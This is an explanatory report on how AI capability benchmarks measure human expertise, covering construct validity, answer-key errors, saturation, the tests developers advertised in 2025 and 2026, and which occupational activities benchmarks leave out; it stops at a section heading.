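# How AI Capability Benchmarks Cover Human Expertise

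## What is a capability benchmark, and what does fidelity to expertise mean?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare what AI models can do. Most widely used benchmarks test large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their tasks range from school arithmetic to research mathematics and programming, and increasingly include the work of professions such as medicine and law. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

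Experts write the questions, supply the answers or set the marking criteria for many benchmarks. Whether a high score means that the model knows what the experts know depends on what the tasks cover and on what "matching an expert" means. In this report, fidelity to expertise means how closely a model's output matches what qualified people know, how sure they are, and where they disagree.

### From an ability to a score

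*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. The benchmark's makers name an ability (the phenomenon), turn it into concrete tasks, choose a metric to score the answers, and use the scores to support a claim about the ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler definition, a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The four-part definition is more useful here because a benchmark can mislead through its choice of phenomenon or its claim even when its questions and scoring are all sound.

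GSM8K, a set of school math word problems from the AI company OpenAI, is one example. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had human writers compose about 8,500 problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and set aside roughly a thousand as the test. In one problem, Mrs. Lim's cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sells all but 24 gallons at $3.50 each. The solver has to work out this morning's 50 gallons, add the three amounts to get 200, subtract 24 to get 176, and multiply by $3.50 to get her earnings of $616.

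The phenomenon here is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the word problems, and the metric is exact match. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) describes one version of that metric, in which software takes the last number in the model's output, strips commas, dollar signs and a final period, and compares what remains with the reference answer. The rule is easy to apply and repeatable, but it can misgrade solutions. A correct solution that ends "she earned $616 by selling 176 gallons" scores zero because the last number is 176. Cobbe and colleagues noticed another problem, which is that a muddled solution gets full marks if it happens to reach the right answer.

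Most of the inference happens when someone draws a claim from a benchmark score. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude from this 75% score that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached a human expert's level of mathematical reasoning. The first claim concerns a criterion, which anyone can observe directly by giving the system the textbook questions. The second concerns a construct, an abstract ability that nobody can observe directly, and the score is much weaker evidence for it.

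### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the test claims to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for attributes that have no single measure, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). The standard view is now that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself, so one benchmark can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. Bean and colleagues, for example, consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but find its validity less clear when scores are interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of puzzle games on LinkedIn that tell fast players they are smarter than 95% of CEOs.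 The times may be accurate, but they are poor evidence about who is smarter.

The psychologist Samuel Messick identified two main ways a score can fail as evidence of an ability. The test may leave out part of the ability (construct under-representation), or the score may depend on something other than the ability (construct-irrelevant variance), as when a model can do the arithmetic but loses points for formatting the answer incorrectly.

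Researchers distinguish several kinds of validity, five of which matter for expertise. Content validity is the extent to which the tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability. GSM8K covers school arithmetic well but includes almost no geometry or proof. Ecological validity is how closely the tasks resemble real settings. A word problem differs from a household budget because it supplies nearly every number the solver needs. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast later performance, for instance whether a model with a high GSM8K score later makes fewer mistakes in somebody's accounts.

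Convergent and discriminant validity concern correlations between tests. If GSM8K measures arithmetic reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other collections of word problems (convergent), and their GSM8K scores should correlate less closely with their scores on a test of chemistry recall (discriminant). Desai and colleagues warn that this logic is harder to apply to AI than to people. Psychologists compare a new test with one they have already validated, but few if any AI benchmarks have been validated. When two "reasoning" benchmarks disagree, one may be bad, or they may rest on different and equally defensible ideas of reasoning.

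Consistent practices for valid AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026.

### Keys, rubrics, judges and baselines

An answer key is the set of answers that a benchmark's authors treat as correct. It suits questions with short answers. For a long answer, such as a legal memo, graders need a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria usually written by professionals.

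A model judge is an AI model that does this grading in place of a person. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports such a check, in which three clinical experts graded 108 model responses to 12 cancer cases. On three of the dimensions they graded, the experts agreed with one another about 69% to 78% of the time, and they agreed with the judge about as often. This is reassuring about the judge, but the experts' disagreements also mean that there was no settled standard to check it against on a fair share of the criteria.

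A human baseline is the score of a defined group of people on the same test, and what it shows depends largely on how that group is defined. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state how many people took part and what resources they had. For the baseline to count as "expert", developers must also name the participants' fields. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) found baselines in 49 of 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text.

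Two test-takers can get equal scores without having equal ability. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a language model a human test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the device may return a number even though the robot has no pulse. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues would first want evidence of measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the underlying trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

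A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap. They use the result, R, to compute an index, S = exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. In calculating that error, they use the square root of the number of test problems so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. With hypothetical scores of 97% for the best model and 95% for the fifth-best on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, R is about 0.44 and S is about 0.83, which they class as high. If the leading models score similarly but well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated instead. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when models reach the human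 baseline, since models at or above that level may still differ measurably.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can raise a model's score without improving the ability being tested, and Bean and colleagues expect it even when developers act in good faith. They point to models that did markedly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, which suggests that some of the original score came from exposure to the test.

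### Four ways to match an expert

People who say that a model "performs at expert level" may mean that it answers experts' questions correctly, produces work experts would accept, reports a field's knowledge along with its doubts and disputes, or represents a particular expert's views. The following case, in which the disease, the specialists and all the figures are invented, shows how much these can differ.

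Suppose a benchmark question describes a 60-year-old woman who has been free of symptoms for a year on a drug for a rare inflammatory disease. It asks whether she should stop at once, taper the dose over six months, continue for life, or switch to another drug. The correct answer in the key is to taper. Among specialists, 60% would taper, 30% would continue for life and 10% would stop at once, and nearly all of them concede that the only evidence is two small trials. Dr. Holt, a well-known specialist, has argued for lifelong treatment for years. Here is how one model might do on this question.

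| Sense of matching | Request | What would match | Model's output | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering experts' questions | Choose one of the four options | "Taper" | "Taper" | Yes |
| Doing experts' work | Write the treatment plan | A plan a specialist would sign | A sensible taper with no blood tests to catch a relapse | No |
| Reporting a field's knowledge | Describe what specialists think and how sure they are | The 60/30/10 split and the weak trials | "Specialists agree on tapering" | No |
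| Speaking for a named expert | Give Dr. Holt's advice | Treatment for life | "Taper" | No |

This model gets full marks on a multiple-choice exam. Another model might describe the split and the weak trials accurately, then choose lifelong treatment and lose the mark. A model that accurately represents Dr. Holt's view has to give an answer that is wrong according to the key, so a better score on questions like this one would show very little about whether a model could represent her.

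The evidence needed also differs from row to row. An answer key is enough to grade the multiple-choice question. For the treatment plan, an evaluator must judge whether a professional would accept it. The International Network's guide excludes that kind of "expert capability assessment" from its scope because it requires expertise in the field concerned. To check the report on the field, an evaluator needs to know how opinion among specialists is distributed, which a single answer key doesn't record. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency-room reasoning, had two attending physicians annotate each diagnostic step independently and a third settle their disagreements, then used the resulting consensus as the ground truth. This is a reasonable way to make a key, but the consensus score alone doesn't show where the physicians disagreed. *ER-Reason* cites a comparable evaluation in which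 physicians gave exactly the same score only 54% of the time. For Dr. Holt, the relevant evidence is what she has written and what she would say if asked, whether or not she is right.

### When the experts are wrong

Suppose that ten years later a large trial shows that patients like this one can safely stop the drug at once. A model that had chosen "stop at once" was correct all along, even though it lost the mark. A model that had told the patient "most specialists recommend stopping" was still wrong, because at the time they did not. An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts about the disease, and faithful if it agrees with expert opinion at the time. Experts are usually worth listening to, so an answer with one of these properties usually has the other, but neither guarantees the other.

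The same gap between matching the answer key and being right appears in GSM8K, where anyone can check the answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports a manual review of suspicious items, including one about how many apples Marin and his neighbour Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the key lists 150, so a model gets credit only if it gives the wrong answer in the key.

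Such errors can change how models rank. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contained serious errors. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, put the share of invalid questions at about 5%, and report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rose from third lowest to second place after the benchmark was revised. However, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) criticises dismissing the last few errors on a saturated benchmark as the result of faulty labels. Leading models still failed consistently on some kinds of question after parts of fifteen such benchmarks were carefully relabelled.

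No fact can settle some disagreements between models and an answer key. In another GSM8K problem, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour and "twice the cost" for each hour after that. The key's answer is $75 ($15 + $30 + $30), but 107 of 134 models kept doubling and answered $105 ($15 + $30 + $60). Land and Bikel find the doubling reading more natural but classify the problem as ambiguous. The best answer would probably point out both readings, but exact-match scoring cannot reward that.

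Arithmetic can be checked without asking anyone's opinion. In the invented clinic, there was no trial to consult when the patient asked, so expert judgement had to take its place. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) offers the sensible rule that validation in such cases "does not privilege (fallible) humans over (fallible) AI". Human judgements are useful there because other people can inspect how the judges applied a stated criterion, and can dispute it. When a model disagrees with the experts, the model, the experts or the criterion may be wrong, and finding out which takes further evidence, such as a trial or a proof. Until that evidence arrives, a patient whose chatbot advises her to stop the drug still needs to know that nine in ten specialists would advise against stopping.

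## What do the most-cited benchmarks test?

AI developers usually announce a new model in a blog post or press release with a table of benchmark scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, argue that these announcements now define the state of the art more than peer-reviewed papers do, for both researchers and the public. To find out what the reported benchmarks measure, they recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers highlighted in 2025.

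### The tests that developers advertised in 2025

The 11 developers were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Baack and colleagues chose them for their models' results on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, and inclusion among the notable models in Stanford's AI Index. These developers released 139 models during the year, and 112 of the announcements highlighted at least one benchmark. Together, they highlighted 231 different benchmarks.

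Developers describe the same test in different ways, so the researchers classified each test by what its own authors say it measures. They used 22 categories, such as coding, maths and factuality, and a test could belong to more than one. They ranked the tests' popularity by the geometric mean of the number of developers and the number of releases that highlighted each, so a company that releases many models can't push its favourite test to the top by itself. A test highlighted in 40 releases from a single developer would score √(1 × 40), or about 6.3, while one highlighted in 16 releases from eight developers would score √(8 × 16), or about 11.3.

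The table groups the 15 most popular tests by their main subject.

| Main subject | Tests (popularity rank) | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPQA Diamond (2), MMLU-Pro (4), MMMU (6), Humanity's Last Exam (9), MMLU (10), MMMLU (joint 11) | Answer exam-style questions from many subjects or, in GPQA Diamond, from the sciences |
| Maths | AIME 2025 (1), AIME 2024 (5), MATH (joint 11), HMMT 2025 (15) | Solve problems from or like those in school and student contests |
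| Coding | LiveCodeBench (3), SWE-bench Verified (7), Aider Polyglot (joint 13) | Write programs or repair existing ones |
| Factual recall | SimpleQA (8) | Answer short factual questions |
| Following instructions | IF-Eval (joint 13) | Obey explicit instructions about the answer |

AIME 2025, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, was the most frequent test but appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. MMMU, whose questions combine text and images, ranked second among Western developers but thirtieth among Chinese ones.

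Baack and colleagues report that maths is the largest ability in the top 15, at 41.7%, followed by reasoning and knowledge at 25.0% and coding at 12.5%. These are shares of the 24 category labels given to the 15 tests. Ten tests are labelled maths, but only four are pure maths tests. The other six are the general knowledge tests, which have the label because the researchers found maths among their subjects. The label looks doubtful for one of these, GPQA Diamond, which contains only chemistry, physics and biology according to the researchers' own breakdown. If each test counts once, under its main subject, general knowledge leads with six tests, followed by maths with four and coding with three. The 41.7% figure therefore exaggerates the lead of maths, though maths is still prominent, with tests of contest problems in first and fifth place.

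### How general are the general knowledge tests?

Nearly three quarters of the announcements highlighted at least one of the five most popular general knowledge tests. Developers usually cite these tests when they want to suggest that a model has broad expertise, so the subjects the tests cover matter. MMMLU is a translation of MMLU, so there are five distinct sets of questions. The last column of the table shows the combined share of science, maths, computing and engineering.

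| Test | Subjects | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Science, technology, engineering and maths 33%, humanities 23%, social sciences 21%, other 23% | 33% |
| MMLU-Pro | Maths and physics 11% each, chemistry and law 9% each, engineering 8%, business, economics, health and psychology 7% each, biology 6%, philosophy 4%, history and computer science 3% each, other 8% | 48% |
| MMMU | Engineering 26%, science 23%, medicine 17%, business 14%, art and design 11%, humanities and social science 9% | 49% |
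| Humanity's Last Exam | Maths 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, humanities and social science 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4%, other 9% | 71%, or 82% with biology and medicine |
| GPQA Diamond | Chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% | 100% |

Baack and colleagues conclude that the five tests mostly cover science and technology, especially maths. That is true of GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam but not of MMLU. When the researchers pooled all the questions, about 42,000, science made up 30.4% and technology and engineering 11.6%, together less than half. Humanities and social sciences made up 18.8%, business 12.1%, health and medicine 11.5%, law 7.3%, and art and design 3.1%. Maths accounted for about a third of the science questions, or roughly a tenth of the total.

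However, pooling counts every question equally, so the large tests outweigh the small GPQA Diamond. Developers also don't use the five tests equally often. Among closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, GPQA Diamond was the most popular benchmark and Humanity's Last Exam came sixth, while MMLU had dropped to thirty-fifth. The typical announcement of a closed model therefore leaned further towards science than the pooled count does.

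It is also unclear whether these questions test knowledge or reasoning. MMLU, from 2020, was meant to measure what models had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on a very large body of text. The other four benchmarks put more weight on reasoning. MMLU-Pro, for example, adds six plausible wrong options to each question and includes more college-level problems. None of the five defines the difference between knowledge and reasoning. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam try to make reasoning necessary by requiring questions whose answers can't be found through a web search. Baack and colleagues rightly object that this confuses scarce information with difficult thinking. The answer to a question about an obscure property of one enzyme may be impossible to find online, but someone who remembers it needs no reasoning to give it.

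Some of the stated aims go well beyond the questions. MMMU and MMLU-Pro are meant to track progress towards "Expert AGI", a system that at least matches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. College-level exam questions could be part of the evidence for that, but they leave open who the skilled adults are and how many of their tasks a model has to do. GPQA has a narrower purpose. It was designed to provide questions hard enough for experiments on how people might supervise an AI system whose answers they can't easily verify. Developers cite GPQA scores as evidence of scientific ability. That may be a fair reading, but it is a different claim from the one GPQA was designed to support, and it needs its own evidence.

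### Who writes the tests, and what developers call them

Of the people who wrote the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% work in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks released in 2025, the shares are 49.3% and 33.0%, and among those that Western developers used, the industry share is 64.5%. Government employees account for only 0.4%. In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's score on a benchmark it had written in whole or in part, and about half of these date from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. A developer may well be the only party willing to pay for a difficult test, but it has a lot of control over the result when it writes the questions, runs the model and decides whether to publish the score.

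Most of the benchmarks are also little help in comparing different companies' models. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release.

Developers who use the same test may not agree about what it measures. LiveCodeBench presents its set of programming problems as an evaluation of coding ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have also listed it under the skills of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. Solving a programming problem does take reasoning, but a reader who sees a "reasoning" score can't tell that the model earned it by writing short programs, and may assume that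 it also measures legal or medical reasoning.

The study covers a single year, so it cannot establish longer trends. It also leaves out model cards, the more technical documents that accompany a release. Developers usually report safety tests there, which helps explain why Baack and colleagues found no safety or bias benchmarks in the announcements. One researcher assigned the categories and the others reviewed them, so the shares for maths or reasoning are less certain than the counts of developers and releases, which depend only on the names in an announcement.

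### What researchers publish

Bean and colleagues, whose review supplied the four-part definition of a benchmark used earlier, looked at the benchmarks researchers publish rather than the ones developers pick for their announcements. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

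Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that answers a user's request. Others used part of a real task, such as carrying out real people's shopping requests on a mock website, or used exam-style questions as a substitute for a real task. About 41% included tasks that the researchers had constructed, and 28.5% included only such tasks. A typical constructed task is an invented conversation followed by questions about what each speaker believes.

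Scoring was more uniform. Exact match was a metric in 81.3% of the benchmarks and the only metric in 40.7%. Model judges were used in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, because the ability (such as "harmlessness") has either many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about four in ten benchmarks therefore start from a widely accepted definition of what they measure.

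Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These checks matter for small tests such as AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. A model that solves 27 of them scores 90%. If the problems are a random sample of all problems of that kind, the standard error of this score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or about 5.5 percentage points. Another model that solves 28 scores 3.3 points higher, but chance could easily produce a gap that small.

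Bean and colleagues also use AIME to illustrate that the problems are not a random sample. Candidates sit the contest without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and success on them may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers. About 12% of the benchmarks used only readily available material like this, and another 27% used some.

A second reviewer independently coded 46 of the papers. Agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are best read as approximate. The review's coverage also ends before most benchmarks for agents appeared.

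### Why maths and code dominate

Benchmarks often test maths and code because both fields, as Baack and colleagues note, come with ready-made material and standard procedures for checking answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can mark a whole contest. Evaluators mark code by running it against a set of tests. Legal memos have no equivalent check, so someone has to pay lawyers to write a rubric, and then to grade each memo or show that a model judge grades as they would.

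Benchmark designers have good reasons to use tasks that are cheap to check. Developers compare many versions of a model, and few could afford to hire a panel of professionals each time. Anyone who repeats the marking gets the same result, which is valuable when the company that publishes a score also sells the model. Contest organisers write new problems every year for human candidates, so the problems are less likely to be in a model's training data, and the organisers have no stake in which model scores highest. In maths, a model can also get credit for outperforming the people who test it, because software can verify a proof that no expert would have found, whereas graders may mark down legal advice that is better than their own.

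An answer is easy to check only if it is settled, so a benchmark either leaves out questions that divide specialists, like the treatment decision in the invented clinic, or marks one option correct. Such questions probably make up a small part of the work in school-level algebra and a large part in history or psychiatry, so a collection of tests that favours easy checking will tend to represent fields like algebra better than fields like history or psychiatry.

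### Release announcements in late 2026

There were already signs of a change in 2025. All 12 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues classified as tests of strategic planning came out that year. During the year, developers also highlighted tests for agents more often, and tests of maths, coding and general knowledge less often.

The shift has since gone much further at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the model it announced in November 2026, gives results on 14 tests. Two test coding, two cybersecurity and two knowledge work, and the rest cover areas including business workflows, scientific research, protein design, computer use and robotics. None is a pure maths test. Humanity's Last Exam is the only one that was also in the 2025 top 15, and the model now takes it with tools.

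OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the same month, has the heading "A new standard for professional work". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI cites tests including Agents' Last Exam for multi-step professional work, Terminal-Bench-Science for scientific research, and Harvey LAB-AA for legal assignments. None of these was in the 2025 top 15 either.

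Maths tests probably appear less often in the tables because they became too easy for the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's previous flagship, still featured FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, but reported a score of 98% and described the test as saturated. It also cited long-standing open problems that the model had helped to solve. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Such results are better evidence of mathematical ability than another contest score, but they are harder to compare because each company chooses which ones to report.

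Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also appears in Anthropic's table, but it has scores on only seven of the 14 tests, and Anthropic made the selection. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks the model third in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), after Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests it discusses are more varied than the developers' own. They include agent tasks and robotics, but also physics problems, factual recall and a version of Humanity's Last Exam, so exam-style questions remain in use even where developers no longer feature them.

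Tests of professional work have created new scoring problems. For AA-Briefcase, one of its knowledge-work tests, Anthropic reports a percentage from a rubric and an Elo rating, which ranks models by how often their work wins head-to-head comparisons. Fable 5.2 scores higher than the company's cheaper Opus 5.5 on the rubric (66.1% to 61.2%) but lower on Elo (1785 to 1800). On one of the cybersecurity tests, each developer's score comes from a different set of tasks, according to a footnote in Anthropic's results table.

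The software that connects a model to a test can affect the score even more. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark, recorded 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with a provider-specific adapter. OpenAI highlighted the higher score in its announcement.

High scores on the newer tests do not settle whether a model can do a particular job. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models, including the two that lead its own capabilities index, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but these were tasks it needed done.

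Some benchmark makers think broad coverage is the wrong goal. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models pay off quickly. They therefore consider it a mistake to build a general test around shares of GDP or around O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%, so the benchmark still has plenty of room to separate strong models. The selection is sensible for an investor, but an insurance underwriter will learn very little from it about whether a model understands underwriting.

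## Which parts of expert work do benchmarks leave out?

Researchers need an inventory of work compiled independently of benchmarks to see what benchmarks leave out. Several have used O*NET, which covers about 1,000 US occupations. O*NET lists roughly 19,000 tasks that belong to particular jobs, and it groups the activities behind them into 41 general work activities that recur across occupations (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, *Working with AI*, 2025). For example, preparing adjusting journal entries is a task for accountants, while getting information is an activity they share with nurses and detectives.

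### Matching benchmark tasks to occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares O*NET with 43 agent benchmarks containing a total of 72,342 tasks. Most test software engineering, web navigation, office work or science. Two test social interaction and two test physical work.

The researchers sorted the tasks by domain and by skill. The domain taxonomy groups tasks by the job they belong to, with 23 job families, such as Legal or Management, that branch into occupations and then into specific tasks. The skill taxonomy groups tasks by what the worker does, starting from four broad categories (information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output) and ending in O*NET's 41 general work activities. Drawing up a company's budget, for example, would count as business and finance by domain, and as getting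 information and analysing data by skill.

Sorting every task would have been expensive, so they sampled 10,288. They drew tasks from the larger benchmarks five at a time until new ones added little variety. GPT-5 then read each task alongside the taxonomies and listed every applicable path from a broad category down to a specific one. It found a valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%.

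Human annotators agreed with 89% to 93% of the model's choices across the two accounts the paper gives of this check. In the main text, two annotators review 90 tasks, and in an appendix, three graduate students review 20 from each benchmark. The students graded the model's answers instead of sorting the tasks themselves, which probably made agreement easier to reach. Some tasks also have no single right category, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing.

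Coverage is the number of paths that at least one task matches, divided by the number of paths in the taxonomy. Suppose the paths are five job families: computing, law, management, healthcare and education. A benchmark's three tasks are two bug fixes and a billing tool for a law firm. The bug fixes match computing, and the billing tool matches computing and law, so the benchmark covers two families out of five, or 40%. Adding a thousand more bug fixes would leave coverage at 40%.

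Wang and colleagues report that the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills. These figures equal 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities, so the count appears coarse enough that a single task about a contract would mark the whole legal family as covered, including judges and court reporters. The broadest single benchmark, OpenAI's GDPval, covers 11 families and 24 activities with 220 tasks.

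### Where the tasks are concentrated

Benchmark tasks are unevenly distributed across occupational families, which coverage alone doesn't show. Most belong to the computer and mathematical family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment according to Wang and colleagues. They also had a model label every O*NET task as digital or physical to estimate how much of each family's work is digital.

| Job family | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples |
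|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of 19,179 examples. This is more than the number of sampled tasks, presumably because a task that matches several families is counted once for each. By this count, the sample from the 43 benchmarks contains fewer than 60 legal examples. The digital shares are less reliable because the labelling model had to label every task either digital or physical, even a disciplinary meeting or a salary negotiation. Some of management's 88% may therefore be conversation that no agent at a computer could take over.

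The collection of 43 benchmarks also has none dedicated to law. It omits the Harvey test of legal assignments, which OpenAI cited in November 2026, so law's share of benchmarks has probably risen since the collection was compiled.

The pattern for skills is similar. A disproportionate share of the tasks involve getting information or working with computers, while very few involve interacting with others. Wang and colleagues stress that the first two activities make up less than 5% of employment, though their own figures of 3.1% and 2.4% add up to 5.5%. They calculated these figures by weighting the number of workers in each occupation by how important the activity is to the job. If the shares of all 41 activities add up to 100%, the average is 2.4%, so neither activity is below average and the small total is less striking than it sounds. The neglect of interaction matters more, because most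 jobs involve other people.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, which is also why maths and code dominate developers' announcements. Management and legal work often have ambiguous goals, and it may take a long time to find out whether a decision was right.

### Working with other people

An activity that agent benchmarks neglect might still have many question-and-answer tests. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) covers both kinds of benchmark. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, wanted to use public scores to shortlist models for banking work. He mapped 452 public benchmarks by hand to O*NET's 41 activities and found that the benchmarks test 24 of them.

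| Activity | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Processing information | 328 | AIME 2025, SWE-bench Verified |
| Making decisions and solving problems | 303 | AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Working with computers | 147 | LiveCodeBench, OSWorld |
| Assisting and caring for others | 21 | HealthBench, MMLU |
| Establishing and maintaining relationships | 6 | EQ-Bench, SocialIQA |
| Working directly with the public | 3 | EQ-Bench, MT-Bench |
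| Developing objectives and strategies | 2 | GDPval-AA, Uniform Bar Exam |

A benchmark can count towards several activities, and more than a third of the 1,750 assignments go to the first two rows. The mapping is also generous. It counts MMLU's multiple-choice questions and a translation test towards caring for others. Another 107 benchmarks count towards inspecting equipment, structures or materials, many because they ask about charts or scanned documents. A stricter mapping would probably match benchmarks to fewer than 24 activities.

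Hudson describes the 17 activities without any benchmark as physical and managerial. Five are physical: general physical work, moving objects, operating vehicles, repairing mechanical equipment, and repairing electronic equipment. The other twelve are scheduling, planning one's own work, controlling resources, communicating with colleagues, coordinating others, directing subordinates, building teams, teaching, coaching, staffing, selling, and resolving conflicts. People do most of this work by talking and writing, so a language model could at least attempt it.

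Wang and colleagues count 35 of 41 activities as covered, while Hudson counts 24 of the same 41. The counts differ partly because Wang and colleagues include two tests of physical work and Sotopia, an interactive test of social intelligence. They also mapped individual tasks to activities, whereas Hudson judged each benchmark as a whole. A single task in which an agent has to message a colleague could put "communicating with supervisors, peers, or subordinates" on Wang and colleagues' list. The number of covered activities depends heavily on the mapping, but in both mappings the benchmarks test information processing far more than work with people.

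Negotiation and coaching are hard to test because the outcome depends on another person. Benchmark makers can simulate that person, as in τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers while following a company's rules. Simulation works best where success is easy to define, as with a refund that the rules either allow or forbid. A manager who gives an unfair appraisal may learn that it was unfair only when the employee resigns six months later, and a simulated employee would have to be very realistic to reproduce that.

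Even when a benchmark includes an occupation's tasks, it may leave out how they fit together. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) looked for benchmarks that would help a government office decide whether to use an agent. These had to use realistic public-sector tasks, link them into a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and report both cost and fairness between groups. In more than 1,300 papers, they found no benchmark that met all these criteria, and only eight that were both process-based and specific to the public sector. Only 1.9% of the papers reported fairness. A language model did the final sorting, and it agreed poorly with human experts about what counts as process-based. Because it accepted more papers than they did, the true number is more likely to be below eight than above it.

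Public administration shows why the links between tasks matter. Rystrøm and colleagues note that discretionary decisions take up a small fraction of a public servant's time. According to reviews they cite, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the failures of MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for unemployment claims, came from focusing too much on the decision and too little on the steps before and after it. A benchmark that gives a model a complete case file and grades its decision would repeat that mistake.

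### Looking for gaps inside a model

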